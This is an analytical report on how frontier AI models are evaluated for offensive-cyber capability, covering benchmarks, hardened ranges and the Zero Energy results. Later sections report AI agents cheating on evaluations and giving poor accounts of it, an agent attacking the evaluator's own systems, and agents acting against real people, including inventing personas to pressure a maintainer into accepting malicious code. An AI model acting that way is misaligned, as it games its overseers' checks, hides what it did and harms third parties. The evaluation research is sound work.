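In September 2026, Irregular published results for two OpenAI models on both its short Atomic Challenges and its long scenarios. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes each short challenge as a test of one basic skill, such as analysing a cipher or a network protocol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
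|---|---|---|
| Short: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long: CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Compounding could explain Sol's drop from 94% to 27%, since an agent that completes each step 94% of the time would finish a chain of 21 steps about 27% of the time. It could also apply to Astra, despite its 100% score, because a perfect score on a limited number of tests does not prove perfect reliability. If Astra's true success rate on such tasks were 98%, it would have a 36% chance of succeeding in all of fifty attempts, but only a 59% chance of finishing a chain of 26 steps.

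Short tasks become less useful for predicting performance on long ones as scores approach 100%, because the difference between 98% and 100% is hard to detect in a short test but can determine whether an agent finishes a long attack.

Detection could be another reason for the failures, because some CyScenarioBench environments contain monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Both models failed about half of the short evasion tasks, so short tasks are not necessarily easy. But the evasion score hardly changed between the two models while the scenario score more than doubled, so the improvement must have come mostly from other skills.

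Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If every scenario counts equally, it averaged about 66% on those nine. Most of its failures were therefore on scenarios it could complete, but not reliably. The scenarios may also need skills that the short challenges don't test, so length may not explain the whole difference between the two scores.

### Depth, information and network size in RangeBench

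A more direct way to study the effect of length is to measure how far agents get along the same route. *RangeFactory* describes RangeBench, a benchmark built for this purpose by researchers mostly at Peking University.

The researchers started with 239 small environments, each with a publicly known vulnerability that an AI agent had exploited. Their software recorded what access each exploit needed and what access it gave, then linked the environments into chains of three machines in separate network segments. Another agent, with instructions for each exploit, attempted every chain from start to finish, and the researchers kept only the ranges it could complete. This produced 287 chains, each in networks of four sizes, for 1,148 ranges.

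Steps that work separately can fail when combined. When the researchers chained vulnerabilities at random, 88.5% of the networks ran properly, but the agent could complete the attack in only 4%. For instance, one exploit might let an intruder read files, while the next requires the ability to run commands. Matching each exploit's results with the next one's requirements raised the completion rate to 43.5%. Also checking practical details, such as whether the network allowed a necessary connection, raised it to 60%.

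The researchers then tested four models without the exploit instructions. Each model had one run per range in each condition, with limits of 300 turns and one hour. The table shows the results when the prompt named the vulnerabilities. The two middle columns are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | First machine | Second, after taking the first | Third, after taking the second | All three |
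|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 87% | 87% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 79% | 83% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 77% | 81% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 70% | 76% | 23.5% |

Depending on the model, 24.5% to 47.0% of the runs that took the first machine failed to finish, which the researchers call a "sustained-compromise gap". Still, the agents finished more often than they would have if they had taken each later machine at the same rate as the first. Kimi K3 took the first machine 73.8% of the time. At that rate on every machine, it would have completed 40% of the ranges, but it completed 55.7%.

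Part of the reason is probably selection. A run in which the model refuses or misunderstands the task usually fails at the first machine, so the runs that continue are those in which the agent is working properly. The figures don't show agents getting worse with every machine they take, although easier exploits later on could hide such a decline. Separating the two would require starting runs from a later machine with the same access already in place, which the researchers acknowledge they did not do.

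Depth mattered more when agents had to work out the route themselves. The last column below is calculated from the researchers' records of Kimi K3's runs at three levels of information.

| Information in the prompt | Took the first machine | Took all three | Finished, of those that took the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry address and goal | 46% | 15% | 33% |
| Also a map of the network | 53% | 20% | 38% |
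| Also the services, their known vulnerabilities and any passwords needed | 74% | 56% | 76% |

Without help, two-thirds of the runs that took the first machine got stuck before the end. The map helped only a little, as in the internal stage of AgentCyberRange, while the list of vulnerabilities helped a lot. The other three models showed the same pattern. This suggests that working out what to attack was a bigger obstacle than carrying out the attack. However, the vulnerabilities were public, so their names may also have helped the models remember how to exploit them.

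A larger network made the attack slower and somewhat less likely to succeed. Every network contained the same chain of three machines, but the smallest had about seven visible machines and the largest about 50. From the smallest to the largest, success rates fell by 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, median tool calls rose by 51% to 74%, and median time by 71% to 84%. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a median of at least 60 minutes on the largest networks, so the time limit may account for part of their decline. But Luna's success rate fell just as much with a median of 35 minutes, so the limit probably isn't the whole explanation.

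These effects are less certain than 1,148 ranges might suggest, because the four versions of each chain are closely related and the researchers count only 287 independent results. Their deliberately cautious method gives a 95% margin of 16 percentage points for a difference between two models or two network sizes. The gaps between neighbouring models and the effect of network size are all smaller than that. However, all four models did worse as the networks grew, which makes a real effect of network size more likely.

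Keeping only the ranges that one agent could complete with instructions may also have made the benchmark easier. When Kimi K3 retried 150 of the rejected ranges, it completed 12, so some of them were valid. An attack through three machines in a row is also short compared with The Last Ones.

### How long runs go wrong

Irregular says that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order, choose between branches or fix errors they caused. It lists several kinds of failure that its benchmark records but doesn't say how often each occurs, so it isn't clear which matters most.

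One reason is that an agent can lose track of what it has found, which machines it controls and what it has already tried. On the ferry company's network, an agent might find the ticket clerk's password on the booking server and then spend 100 rounds looking for the file server. By then, compaction may have removed the password from its record, in which case the agent fails to log in even though it can find passwords and use them. A separate test of the login would miss this problem because the evaluator would put the password in the prompt.

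An agent may also have an outdated picture of the network. If it crashes a service or changes a setting, it may issue later commands as if nothing had changed. Irregular lists such mismatches between an agent's actions and the real state of the system among the failures that appear only when tasks are combined.

Fruitless persistence means continuing with an approach that can't work. In a short challenge, the agent fails only that challenge as a result. In a range, an agent that uses 60 million of its 100 million tokens on a decoy machine has only 40 million left for the rest of the attack. A second or third attempt often succeeds, so telling agents to give up sooner would not solve the problem. The agent has to judge whether a failure was bad luck or a sign that the approach is wrong.

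An agent recovers poorly when it fails to work out what went wrong. *RangeFactory* is one of the few papers to measure how much a diagnosis helps. While building the ranges, the researchers collected 77 failed runs that they attributed to the agent and not to the network. Giving the agent another 100 turns rescued 14 of these runs. Giving it the same 100 turns and a diagnosis from a second agent that had examined the failure rescued 31, more than twice as many. These agents had instructions for each exploit, so the result may differ for agents without them.

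An evaluator can test whether an agent failed a step because it lost track of earlier findings. She saves the network as it was just before that step and starts a new run from there, giving the agent a short summary of everything it had discovered. If the agent now succeeds several times, it probably had the necessary skill but had lost track of something. If it keeps failing, the step itself is probably too hard for it.

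### Why ranges rank models less precisely

Many short tasks are usually better than a few ranges for ranking models, even though ranges look more like real attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses both to compare models. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, based on five attempts at each of 70 tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5.

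Both open models looked weaker on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell below the older Sonnet 4.5. Results on AISI's other ranges were broadly similar. AISI still treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are so few of them.

An evaluator can get results on 70 problems or ten results on one network with roughly the same maximum number of tokens. At 2.5 million tokens per attempt, 350 attempts at the narrow tasks can use up to 875 million, while ten runs on The Last Ones can use up to a billion.

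Those ten runs also share the same bottlenecks. Suppose two models are equally skilled except that only one can use a technique needed at step 12. That model might finish the range while the other stops at step 11 every time, a difference of 21 steps. On the narrow suite, the same technique might decide a single task and change the score by 1.4 percentage points. More runs on the same range would measure each model's performance there more precisely, but the results would still depend on that one technique. Building more ranges would reduce that dependence.

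On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI cannot tell from the number of steps completed whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long attack going. If it lacked only that one skill, it could be close to Opus 4.6 on most other networks, but if it has trouble with long attacks in general, its results on narrow tasks overstate what it could do in a real intrusion.

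## What hardening and active defence change

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company with weak defences, a planted attack path and nobody watching the network. An evaluator can make such a range more realistic by configuring the machines securely, leaving out the planted path, or adding a defender who detects the intruder and responds. Each change tests a different ability and causes its own scoring problems, though people may call any of the resulting ranges "hardened".

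### Three separate changes

The designers of the invented ferry company's network could harden it by deleting the old backup that contains the administrator's password, requiring a second proof of identity at every login, and letting the ticket clerk open only the files a clerk needs. The hardened network tests whether an agent can get in when the common mistakes are missing. The score applies only to those settings and software versions, and it goes out of date as vendors fix flaws. To find out which protection stopped an agent, the evaluator has to switch the protections off one at a time and repeat the runs.

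Without a planted path, the agent has to find a weakness the designers don't know about, as real attackers often do. But the evaluator then has no reference solution to prove that the range is solvable. If every agent fails, the agents may lack the skill or the network may have no way in. The first success proves that a route exists, which makes other models' failures more informative. The evaluator also has no planned steps to count, which makes partial credit difficult.

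Adding a defender tests whether the agent can reach its goal before someone stops it. The score then depends on the defender's skill as well as the agent's, and human defenders learn from one run to the next. A defender could stop every agent by disconnecting all the machines at the first odd event, but that would also halt the organisation's normal work. The evaluator must therefore include real or simulated ordinary users in the range and count false alarms.

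A range can have any combination of the three. An intruder can take as long as she likes to attack a hardened network that nobody watches, but she may get into a badly configured network within minutes and lose her access an hour later if its security team is alert.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI published its results on Zero Energy on 1 December 2026. The range is securely configured and has no planted attack path, but it includes only a small part of a real company's active defence. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

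The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and machines, which serve the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Help Net Security lists some of its protections:

- Staff use single sign-on, so one central service handles their logins.
- Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation.
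- The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic.
- Endpoint protection, which is security software on individual machines, blocks or reports suspicious activity.

The US security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, citing another website, that the NCSC found no complete route to the goal. A review like this makes an obvious way in less likely, but a range with a sound design can still have a mistake in one device's settings, as Zero Energy did.

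SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network, five days before AISI started testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The partnership could hardly have changed whether a run counted as a success, because the agent had to produce a specific secret. It is more relevant to the range's difficulty, so it helps that the NCSC, which has no such partnership, also looked at the design.

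Each agent started on a Kali Linux machine that was connected to the network, but it had no account on that network. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the company. To prove it had done so, it had to recover the built-in administrator account's password hash, a scrambled version of the password that Windows stores in place of the original. AISI gave the agents no guidance beyond this objective and switched off internet access, so they could not look anything up during a run.

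### The results

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. The costs are estimates based on OpenAI's public prices.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed for The Last Ones in April. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median doesn't reflect how long the slowest runs took, so the average cost per success may be higher than the table suggests.

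An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 successes in 11 runs is 74% to 100%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would make it 65% to 99%, so the exclusion makes little difference. The interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes is 76% to 100%.

In Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so success rate doesn't distinguish them. The newer model took just over a third as long as the older one and cost about two-fifths as much.

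The other models' success makes it more likely that GPT-5.6 Sol failed because it lacked a skill the Astra models have, provided that it had the same starting position and a comparable budget. If Sol had been the only model tested, its failures could have meant that the network was impossible to break into.

The agents treated the attack as a research problem. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The range itself may be part of the reason, because an agent has less need to do research on a network with a planted weakness. But Sol faced the same kind of network and never solved it, so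 the newer models' abilities must also matter.

The result also surprised the people who built the range. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Experts find it hard to rate the difficulty of a range with no known solution because they can't list the steps or time a person completing them.

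### How hardened the range really was

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than AISI had intended. The clearest was the router error, which let the models skip the company's outward-facing machines.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models had started from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without login credentials. The runs therefore show what the models could do from inside without a password, which is still a demanding test, but not whether either model could have broken in from outside. The results are still fairly comparable with those from AISI's earlier ranges, which also began with initial access.

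The router error made the network less secure than the label "hardened" implies, but the network was still realistic, because real companies make router mistakes too. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. If a model succeeds much less often from outside, the difference will show how hard the first stage is.

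AISI had also turned off Windows protections called virtualization-based security. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps certain login secrets in a part of memory that the rest of Windows can't read. These protections need Windows to run a small virtual machine, which did not work well because the range's computers were already virtual machines. Attackers often use stolen credentials to move between machines, so turning off Credential Guard may have removed an important obstacle. Other evaluators who build ranges from virtual machines could have the same problem.

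The systems also had only security updates from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Many organisations take longer than that to install updates, but a well-run one would have had later fixes. AISI could measure how much these two conditions mattered by repeating the successful attacks on updated machines with the protections on. If the attacks still worked, the conditions didn't matter much, but if they failed, AISI would need new runs because the agents might find a different route.

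Some of the remaining differences favour the agents, and others work against them. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services for managing logins, and AISI says few companies today keep all their systems on their own premises. An agent's success on this network may therefore not carry over to cloud systems. But the network also lacked real users to deceive and the forgotten old equipment that accumulates in real companies, both of which often help attackers.

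The goal was also narrow. Recovering one password hash proves that the agent could control the research systems, but AISI did not test whether the agent could then copy the research out or disrupt the company.

### Real products in FrontierCyber

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite also has no planted weaknesses, but it uses real products instead of a simulated company. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular rates as Elite.

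The increase from 34 to 86 is too large to be chance, unless many of the challenges depend on the same few weaknesses. FrontierCyber's percentages are harder to interpret, because the best possible score is unknown. In a CTF suite, a perfect agent could solve every challenge that isn't broken. In FrontierCyber, some of the 140 challenges that Astra failed may have no solution, because nobody placed a weakness in those products. Astra's 38% therefore doesn't measure how much of the necessary skill it has. Scores could also fall over time without any change in the models, if vendors fix the flaws that agents find.

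The successes are more informative than the failures, because in each one an agent reached a verifiable goal on a product people use. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, because the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets. The company added that this ability "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

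AISI, by contrast, found that the same model solved a hardened network in every completed run, but the two organisations probably measured different kinds of hardening. Zero Energy follows many good practices, but it had older patches, missing Windows protections and a router error. An attacker can also combine small weaknesses in several components of a network, but has fewer options against a single, thoroughly secured product. The tests may also have given agents different amounts of time, and GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost two days. Evaluators would avoid some of this confusion if they listed the protections on any target they call "hardened".

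### Detection and response

None of these results shows whether an agent could defeat a security team. In July 2026, AISI still said its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI planned to simulate environments with both endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no people or AI systems responding to incidents.

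An agent that succeeds under these conditions has got past the automatic blocking, but it may have set off many alerts that nobody was there to read. Even a very noisy attack would get full marks if the security software didn't stop it.

With a defender in the range, the attack becomes a race. Suppose the agent needs T hours to reach its goal and the defenders need d hours after an alert to find it and remove it from the network. An alert stops the attack only if it comes at least d hours before the agent would finish. If the agent sets off r alerts per hour, on average, that the defenders recognise as an attack, its chance of winning is:

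P = e^(−r × (T − d))

This applies when T is greater than d. If the agent needs less time than the defenders, it always wins. The next table uses GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time and the two median times from Zero Energy. It assumes one such alert every ten hours. The alert rate and the response times are invented.

| Time the agent needs | Defenders take 1 hour | Defenders take 8 hours | Defenders take 24 hours |
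|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 15.4 hours | 24% | 48% | 100% |
| 42.6 hours | 2% | 3% | 16% |

The two Astra models were equally successful without defenders, but in this example the faster one, which needs 15.4 hours, is 15 times as likely to finish before defenders with a one-hour response time can stop it. An agent's speed could therefore decide the result of a defended test, even though it barely affects the success rate in an undefended one. The defenders' response time matters just as much, because a team that takes a full day to act would never stop the faster agent, even if its software detected the attack immediately.

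Real attacks would not follow the formula closely. An agent that knows someone is watching could work more slowly to avoid attention, which would lower r but raise T. It might also hide a second way into the network so that it could get back in after being removed. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent's times from an undefended range would hold in a defended one. She has to run the agent against a defender and record when the first alert came, when somebody acted on it, and how far the agent had got.

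There is little direct evidence on stealth. In Irregular's short evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that agents don't automatically get better at avoiding notice as they get better at breaking in. But short tests can't show how much suspicion an agent arouses over 15 hours.

In a case study it published in July 2026, AISI used several frontier models over two weeks to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy (a version for testing changes) of its own cloud research platform. The models helped its staff find and fix several real problems, and a basic alerting system flagged none of this activity.

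The lack of alerts does not show that the models were stealthy. An alerting system can fail to raise an alert because an intruder is careful, or because nobody configured it to detect that kind of activity. AISI could test for the second explanation by having a person carry out an obviously suspicious action. If that raises no alert either, the monitoring has a gap, and the lack of alerts can't be used to judge the models. The case study is still a useful warning for organisations that rely on basic alerts, because an intruder might not trigger them either.

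The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a related effort to test frontier models in the UK government's own cyber defence. Tests on real systems include the clutter that ranges leave out. However, staff usually run them with permission and for a different purpose, so these tests can't replace an experiment in which defenders try to stop an intruder.

AI defenders could make these experiments cheaper to repeat, because an evaluator can reset the defenders after every run so that they don't remember the previous attack. The attack-and-defence contests in the Cybersecurity AI Benchmark already set agents against each other, but the scaffold affected the results so much that an agent on either side may have won against a badly set-up opponent.

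Alias Robotics, whose researchers built the benchmark, has a commercial interest in showing that security agents are useful. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but other groups should repeat them with their own defenders. A convincing experiment would run the same attacking agent on the same network with no defender, then separately with a basic alerting system, an AI defender and an experienced human team. If the attacker's success rate fell only against the human team, that would be good evidence that automated defences are not yet enough.

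### From a range to real organisations

In April, AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. After Zero Energy, AISI could say something similar about a network with much better security. It regards the new results as a minimum. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person guiding the agent might improve on them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though criminals may more commonly use them that way.

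A test result sets a minimum for an agent's skill under the test's conditions. If an agent solves Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, a better scaffold can only help it do so faster or more cheaply, or solve something harder. But the agent could still do worse on a real network, where it might have to get in from outside and avoid a security team, so the result doesn't set a minimum success rate against every organisation.

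The NCSC's Peter Haigh was cautious about hardened organisations in general, and said the test does not prove that a model could evade a capable security operations team. But he considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters.

His argument depends on many real networks being easier targets than Zero Energy, and the NCSC is well placed to judge that. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* summarises its annual report for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways:

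- attackers exploited applications that were open to the public;
- they sent deceptive messages, known as phishing;
- they misused valid accounts;
- they exploited services that allow remote access.

These figures support Haigh's view that attackers often get in through familiar weaknesses. All four are ways of getting in from outside, a stage that the router error let the models skip in Zero Energy. The range also had no real staff to receive a deceptive message, and the agents began without a valid account to misuse. So the NCSC's estimate is a reasonable judgement based on two kinds of evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. An evaluator could do so by hiring out a capable model for supervised, authorised attacks on a varied sample of companies and publishing the share it broke into.

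Detection might protect some of these companies. According to Diario TI, Haigh said that the attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. A company with no one on duty at night could give an agent eight hours or more before anyone responds.

An attacker would also face the models' safeguards, which AISI had switched off. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but a refusal rate for single requests doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would complete a whole intrusion. The attacker would need the model to comply with many requests, which makes the task harder, but could also rephrase the ones it refused.

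Safeguards of this kind will offer less protection once open-weight models reach Astra's level. Haigh expects that to happen during 2027, because AISI's reports put open models four to six months behind. AISI warned that its July comparison did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The date is therefore plausible but uncertain. Organisations have a good reason to prepare anyway, because they need time to replace old systems.

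### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

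OpenAI had rated earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one level below Critical. It at first could not rule out Critical for Astra, and by December 2026 it had classified both Astra models at that level. Constantin reports that AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with that classification.

FrontierCyber is the better evidence of whether a model meets the first definition, because it uses real products. GPT-6 Astra found serious vulnerabilities in many of them but did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which suggests that it did not meet this definition in September. Zero Energy does little to change that conclusion, because its network was simulated.

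It is better evidence for the second definition. The agents worked without human help and devised techniques AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The network was hardened, apart from the exceptions above. The objective was more specific than "take over this company" because it named a particular account, but the agents had to work out how to reach it. The main doubt is whether the attack was complete, because the router error let the models skip the first stage. A successful run from the planned outside position would settle most of that doubt.

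The missing security team matters less for judging whether a model meets OpenAI's threshold than for judging the risk to real organisations. OpenAI's definition refers to hardened targets but doesn't require anyone to be defending them, so a model could meet it and still be stopped by a competent team that responds within an hour.

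## When a solved task does not show the intended skill

An agent can earn the point for a challenge by finding the flag in a leftover file instead of breaking into the target. In December 2025, CAISI reported that a search of its own evaluation records had turned up several ways to solve a task without the skill being tested.

Sometimes the flag was exposed, as when agents found one Cybench flag in a configuration file they should not have been able to reach. On three occasions, GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by looking up the answer, and o3 did so once. Every model also tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench challenge, but no guess was right.

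A flaw in the test can also let an agent pass without showing the intended skill. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to use a particular known vulnerability to cause a visible effect, such as making a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead made the server stop responding by flooding it with data, and the scorer counted this as a success because it checked only the server's state. Several models found loopholes of this kind, often in the same tasks.

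A result can still be valid when the agent takes an unplanned route. CAISI asks whether the agent used information that would be missing from the real setting the test imitates. Administrators do leave passwords in files, so an agent that finds one has done what an intruder would do. An agent that finds the benchmark's answers, however, has used information that no company would have on its servers. The router error in Zero Energy was a realistic mistake, so the successes there still count.

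### Tracing a flag through the record of a run

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes CTF-Abacus, software that uses the record of a run to work out how the agent obtained the flag. It first puts the agent's commands and their outputs in order. A language model then labels each step with its attack stage and technique, and identifies the first step that exploited the target. The software also finds where the flag first appeared.

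The software counts an attack as demonstrated if the target returned the flag after an exploiting step, and treats the flag as exposed if the target returned it without one. It classes flags from outside websites as looked up, and people examine any flag that first appeared in the model's reasoning.

The researchers applied this to 1,435 attempts by six models, which recovered 1,056 flags. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages and totals.

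| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in its reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed, with no demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Guessed, leaked during the run, or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

About 27% of the flags came without a demonstrated attack, and 16% had no acceptable evidence behind them. The share without acceptable evidence ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, a small set of contest challenges, to 31.0% on Cybench.

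Two of the shortcuts began with a fault in the test. In one InterCode-CTF challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed to examine. It called the challenge well known and produced the flag anyway. In a Cybench challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' write-up online and copied the flag. The scorer recorded both runs as successes, but it should have recorded that the challenges had not worked.

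Security researchers checked 92 of the software's verdicts by making their own judgments before seeing them. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an agent had demonstrated an attack and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag was exposed. The second percentage fits 13 agreements out of 15, a small sample, so the count of exposed flags is fairly rough. The software also had no reference solutions to compare the runs with. On a very easy challenge, opening a file may be the intended solution, and the researchers acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell whether it is.

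The researchers also tried a quicker check, which classified flags by keywords in the command that revealed them. It marked 28.2% of the flags from demonstrated attacks as suspicious and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was useless for telling them apart. A command that lists the readable text in a program may be sensible analysis or may expose a flag the challenge's author forgot to hide, depending on what the agent did before and what the command returned.

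If only demonstrated attacks count, every model's score falls by 17 to 23 percentage points, and the new ranking has a correlation of 0.60 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. With only six models, a few close scores could account for much of the change in ranking. The strict rule also removes credit for the 115 flags that models worked out correctly, for example by solving a cipher without running any code. Counting those flags and excluding only the unsupported ones would be fairer.

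Evaluators can't solve the problem just by deleting bad challenges. Only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models. Even with credit for reasoning, a third of the challenges that any model solved had both supported and unsupported solves.

### How often agents try to cheat

A flag may be exposed by accident, without any action by the agent. Cheating means reaching the scored result by a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it examined sometimes attempted this in hacking tasks without being prompted. AISI uses "cheating" without implying that the model intends to deceive.

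AISI had a language model read the record of each run and mark any cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate is 67 out of 475 runs, and the other models' percentages are consistent with 475 runs each. Assuming that number, the 95% Wilson intervals are 11% to 18% for GPT-5.4 and 6% to 11% for Mythos Preview. The difference between them is probably real, but neighbouring models in the table are too close to rank. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and it thinks training methods matter more.

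The rates are lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. They also count all detected attempts to cheat, many of which fail, so a 14.1% rate does not mean that 14.1% of runs earned an undeserved point. AISI manually reviews the records behind its published results and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected them.

Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for this review, because models did not consistently admit to cheating. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often called a forbidden action acceptable.

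The models' written reasoning was also weak evidence of whether they had cheated. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it decides when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would break the rules and then took it anyway.

### Three estimates from the same runs

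An evaluator who finds that an agent cheated in a run still has to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task properly three times, fails three times and cheats successfully four times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are discarded, and 70% if they count as successes.

METR (2026) faced this choice when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. It had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model tested in the same type of scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

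| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference is due entirely to the scoring rule. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, that difference equals around 20 months of progress.

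Counting cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate of what the model demonstrated, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have done about as well in them as in the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most useful for estimating a high horizon, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting the shortcuts as successes measures the ability to exploit the test.

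METR considered none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A better estimate would need new runs with the loopholes closed. Evaluators of hacking skill have the added difficulty of making the boundary very clear when a task tells an agent to break into one system and leave the next one alone.

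### When agents act outside the test

Some agents look for shortcuts outside the system they are meant to attack. A configuration mistake had made one of AISI's hacking tasks impossible to solve, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

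A more serious incident took place from 25 to 28 July 2026, while AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5's actions came from 9 of its 43 runs, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), and Sol's came from one of its 35.

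In the most serious case, an agent that could not solve the range mistook a public software project on GitHub for part of it. The agent proposed malicious code to the project and invented people to pressure a volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented harm.

The agents did not have to escape from anything. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Its account identifies several faults in the design:

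- In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.
- Nobody had told the agents to keep away from outside systems or not to deceive people.
- AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions.
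- AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved.

The faulty prompts only partly explain what happened, because some agents did the same things with correct instructions. The models were not solely responsible either, since any one of several ordinary precautions might have prevented or limited the harm.

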